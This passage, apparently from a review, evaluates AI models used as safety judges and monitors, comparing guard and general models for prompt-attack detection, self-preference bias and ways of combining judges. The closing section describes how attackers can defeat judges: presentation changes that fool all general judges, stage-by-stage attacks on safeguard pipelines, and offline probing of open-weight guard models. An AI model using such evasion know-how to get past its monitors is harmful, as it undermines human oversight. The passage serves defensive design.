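The evidence from larger commercial models is harder to interpret. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 3,000 replies from models in all three families on a scale from 0 to 5. The replies came from mental-health, companion and coaching conversations. Gemini gave its own family's replies an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. Claude scored its own family's replies 0.12 lower than the other judges did. Keeman and Keeman describe this as strong self-preference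 in Gemini and mild self-criticism in Claude.

The result changes after adjusting for each judge's general strictness. In the published averages, Gemini also scored the other families' replies about 0.6 points higher than the other judges did, so only about 0.4 points of its leniency were specific to its own family. Claude scored the other families' replies about 0.9 points lower than the other judges did, so by its usual standards it was about 0.8 points lenient towards its own. Claude's leniency need not be favouritism, because if its replies were the best, all three judges would have scored them near the top of the scale, where there is little room to differ.

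### Guard models and general models as judges

A developer who wants an unrelated judge can choose a guard model or instruct a general model to judge. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, compared both kinds for Singapore's government technology agency. They tested them on 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots, including some chosen because they resemble attacks, and 159 attacks generated by software. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

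| Judge | Kind | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | General | 34 (21%) | 3 (0.4%) | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 27 (17%) | 15 (1.9%) | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 17 (11%) | 28 (3.6%) | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | General | 21 (13%) | 30 (3.9%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 13 (8%) | 37 (4.8%) | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guard | 42 (26%) | 15 (1.9%) | 0.5 |
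| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Guard | 73 (46%) | 74 (9.6%) | 1.0 |

Most of the differences between the general models could come from strictness, since the judges that missed fewer attacks mostly flagged more harmless prompts. GPT-5 mini, a general model, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model, are easier to compare because each flagged 15 harmless prompts. GPT-5 mini missed 27 attacks, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 42.

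Some of this advantage may come from the instructions. Le and colleagues wrote detailed ones telling the general models to classify the user's intent and criticise their own draft verdict before deciding. The same models did worse with the instructions from OpenAI's guardrail software. The test also didn't include a model screening its own output, and the attacks targeted the chatbots, not the judges.

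The choice of test material can matter more than the choice of judge. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared a general model with specialised detectors on a mixture that was mostly prompt injections. The general model was the best at ranking attacks above harmless text, but with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, every method missed at least 87% of the attacks. GPT-5 mini's 17% in Singapore therefore can't be assumed to hold for a different set of attacks.

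Some unrelated judges catch almost no unsafe replies. Keeman and Keeman also tested seven open models as judges of replies from GPT, Claude and Gemini, using the same instructions they gave the commercial judges. Three often failed to produce a verdict the software could read. Three others followed the format but gave nearly every reply high marks. Of these, Qwen3 14B caught 2% of the unsafe replies, and Qwen3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 caught none. Only Gemma 4 26B regularly used the low end of the scale, and it still missed 69% of the unsafe replies.

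A reply counted as unsafe if the average of the three commercial judges marked it as a failure, so the open models may have been right in some cases. But Keeman and Keeman consider that average too lenient, which makes the misses look worse. A stricter threshold wouldn't make Qwen3 14B a useful judge, because its ranking of the 3,000 replies was almost unrelated to the commercial judges' ranking (a correlation of 0.01). The study concerns psychological safety and included no jailbreaks. Keeman and Keeman also use the result to argue for a judge they trained themselves.

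### Combining judges

Two judges usually look better than one if testers ignore the extra false alarms. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair in Karne's test cut the number of missed requests from 153 to 108, out of 344. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. The second monitor therefore accounted for 8 of the 45 extra catches, and loosening gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold would have produced the other 37.

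Karne compared pairs of monitors with the best single monitor, holding the total false-positive rate at 1%. No pair did better when it blocked every request that either monitor flagged, and only one of the 21 pairs did better when the two scores were averaged. Stacking all seven monitors missed 184 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have by chance.

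Le and colleagues also tried weighted combinations of the general models. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a judge misses fewer attacks and raises fewer false alarms. Four of the ten pairs scored higher than their better member, two of the ten groups of three scored higher than the best pair within them, and no group of four scored higher than the best group of three within it. The best pair was GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 mini, both from OpenAI, which scored 0.896. GPT-5.1 scored 0.886 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.880 alone. With only 159 attacks, these gaps amount to a few prompts, but they don't support choosing a second judge just because another company made it.

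#### Any objection or a majority

The rule for combining verdicts determines whether extra judges mainly catch more harmful answers or reduce false alarms. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of harmful answers and flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 1% |
| Block if any of three objects | 0.1% | 3% |
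| Block if at least two object | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Blocking on any objection suits a service where one harmful answer could do great damage, while a majority vote improves on a single judge in both columns. To keep the total false-positive rate at 1%, a developer would have to hold each judge's rate to about 0.3% under the any-objection rule, but could let it rise to nearly 6% under the majority rule. The any-objection rule's stricter thresholds help explain why Karne's pairs gained so little.

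These figures hold only if the judges' errors are independent, and the measured judges' errors are not. Two judges that miss the same harm can outvote a third that catches it, and averaging scores can have the same effect. In Keeman and Keeman's study, Gemini gave full marks to a reply that failed to seek urgent help for a user at immediate risk of self-harm. The three judges' scores averaged more than 3 out of 5, well above the failure threshold of 2.5.

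The effect of one unusual judge depends on how the panel's votes are combined. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judges from five developers, none of them Anthropic, to decide whether 6,840 attempted jailbreaks had worked. GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% of the answers harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged 20.0% harmful, and the other three fell between 58% and 66%. Used as a filter, this panel would have blocked at least 66.5% of the answers if one objection were enough, and at most 20.0% if all five judges had to agree. The study counted a jailbreak as successful if four judges agreed, which limits the effect of one lenient judge. This rule sensibly avoids exaggerated counts, but a live filter using it would release an answer that three of the five judges considered harmful.

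### What a second model costs

A second judge adds refusals of harmless requests whenever it can block answers by itself, and interactions between safeguards can add more, as they did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled system. Replacing the judge doesn't necessarily add refusals. In Singapore, GPT-5.1 flagged 3 harmless prompts and Gemini 3 Flash flagged 37, so the effect on users depends on the developer's choice of judge and threshold.

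Most of the delay comes from making another call, which a self-check also requires. Switching to a smaller or faster model can reduce the delay. gpt-oss-safeguard took about half a second per prompt, while the general models took between 1.4 and 5.9 seconds. Two judges running at the same time delay an answer only as long as the slower one does.

Using a different model as the judge can also raise or lower the cost. A small judge costs less per answer than a second run of a large generator. But a developer who runs an open model on its own hardware already has the generator loaded and would need extra memory for another model. Using another company's model also means sending that company users' conversations and depending on its service. Keeman and Keeman had to replace one of their intended judges because its supplier allowed only about 8.5 requests a minute.

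A judge from another developer may also apply a different standard for harm. When Ma and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-8B on conversations built from AdvBench, Qwen3Guard rated 42% of the answers safe, while StrongREJECT, an automated grader for jailbreaks, rated 77% safe. On CoSafe, another set of conversations, Qwen3Guard rated 93% safe and StrongREJECT 32%. Because the stricter judge on one set was the more lenient on the other, adjusting a single threshold could not make their ratings agree on both.

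If the judge and the generator follow different policies, the judge will block some answers that the developer meant the generator to give and pass others that the generator should have refused to give. A judge from the generator's own family has the advantage of being more likely to follow the same policy. Another way to align the two is to use a guard model that applies a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, provided that it follows the policy accurately.

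### What an attacker has to do

The best argument for using a different model as the judge is that it makes the pipeline harder for attackers to adapt to. An attacker has to make one model write the harmful answer and the other approve it. With a self-check, anyone who can use the generator can also practise on the judge, by asking the same model whether a piece of text is harmful. An attacker can't practise on a separate judge that the public can't query, and may not know which model it is.

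However, a single manipulation might get past both a self-check and an unrelated replacement model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested changes to the presentation of harmful answers that left their content intact, and these fooled every general model in the study. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier research on groups of classifiers, which also implies that an attacker who finds a property shared by all the members can defeat the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one. They also cite an attack that broke a pipeline of safeguards one stage at a time.

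A dedicated classifier in the same study of jailbreak judges resisted the changes that fooled the general models, until the attacker had access to its weights. This favours a specialised judge, but only while its weights stay private. Anyone can download the weights of Llama Guard 3, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. A developer who replaces a private model's self-check with one of these gets a judge with different weaknesses, but an attacker who learns which one it is can search for them offline, with no limit on attempts.
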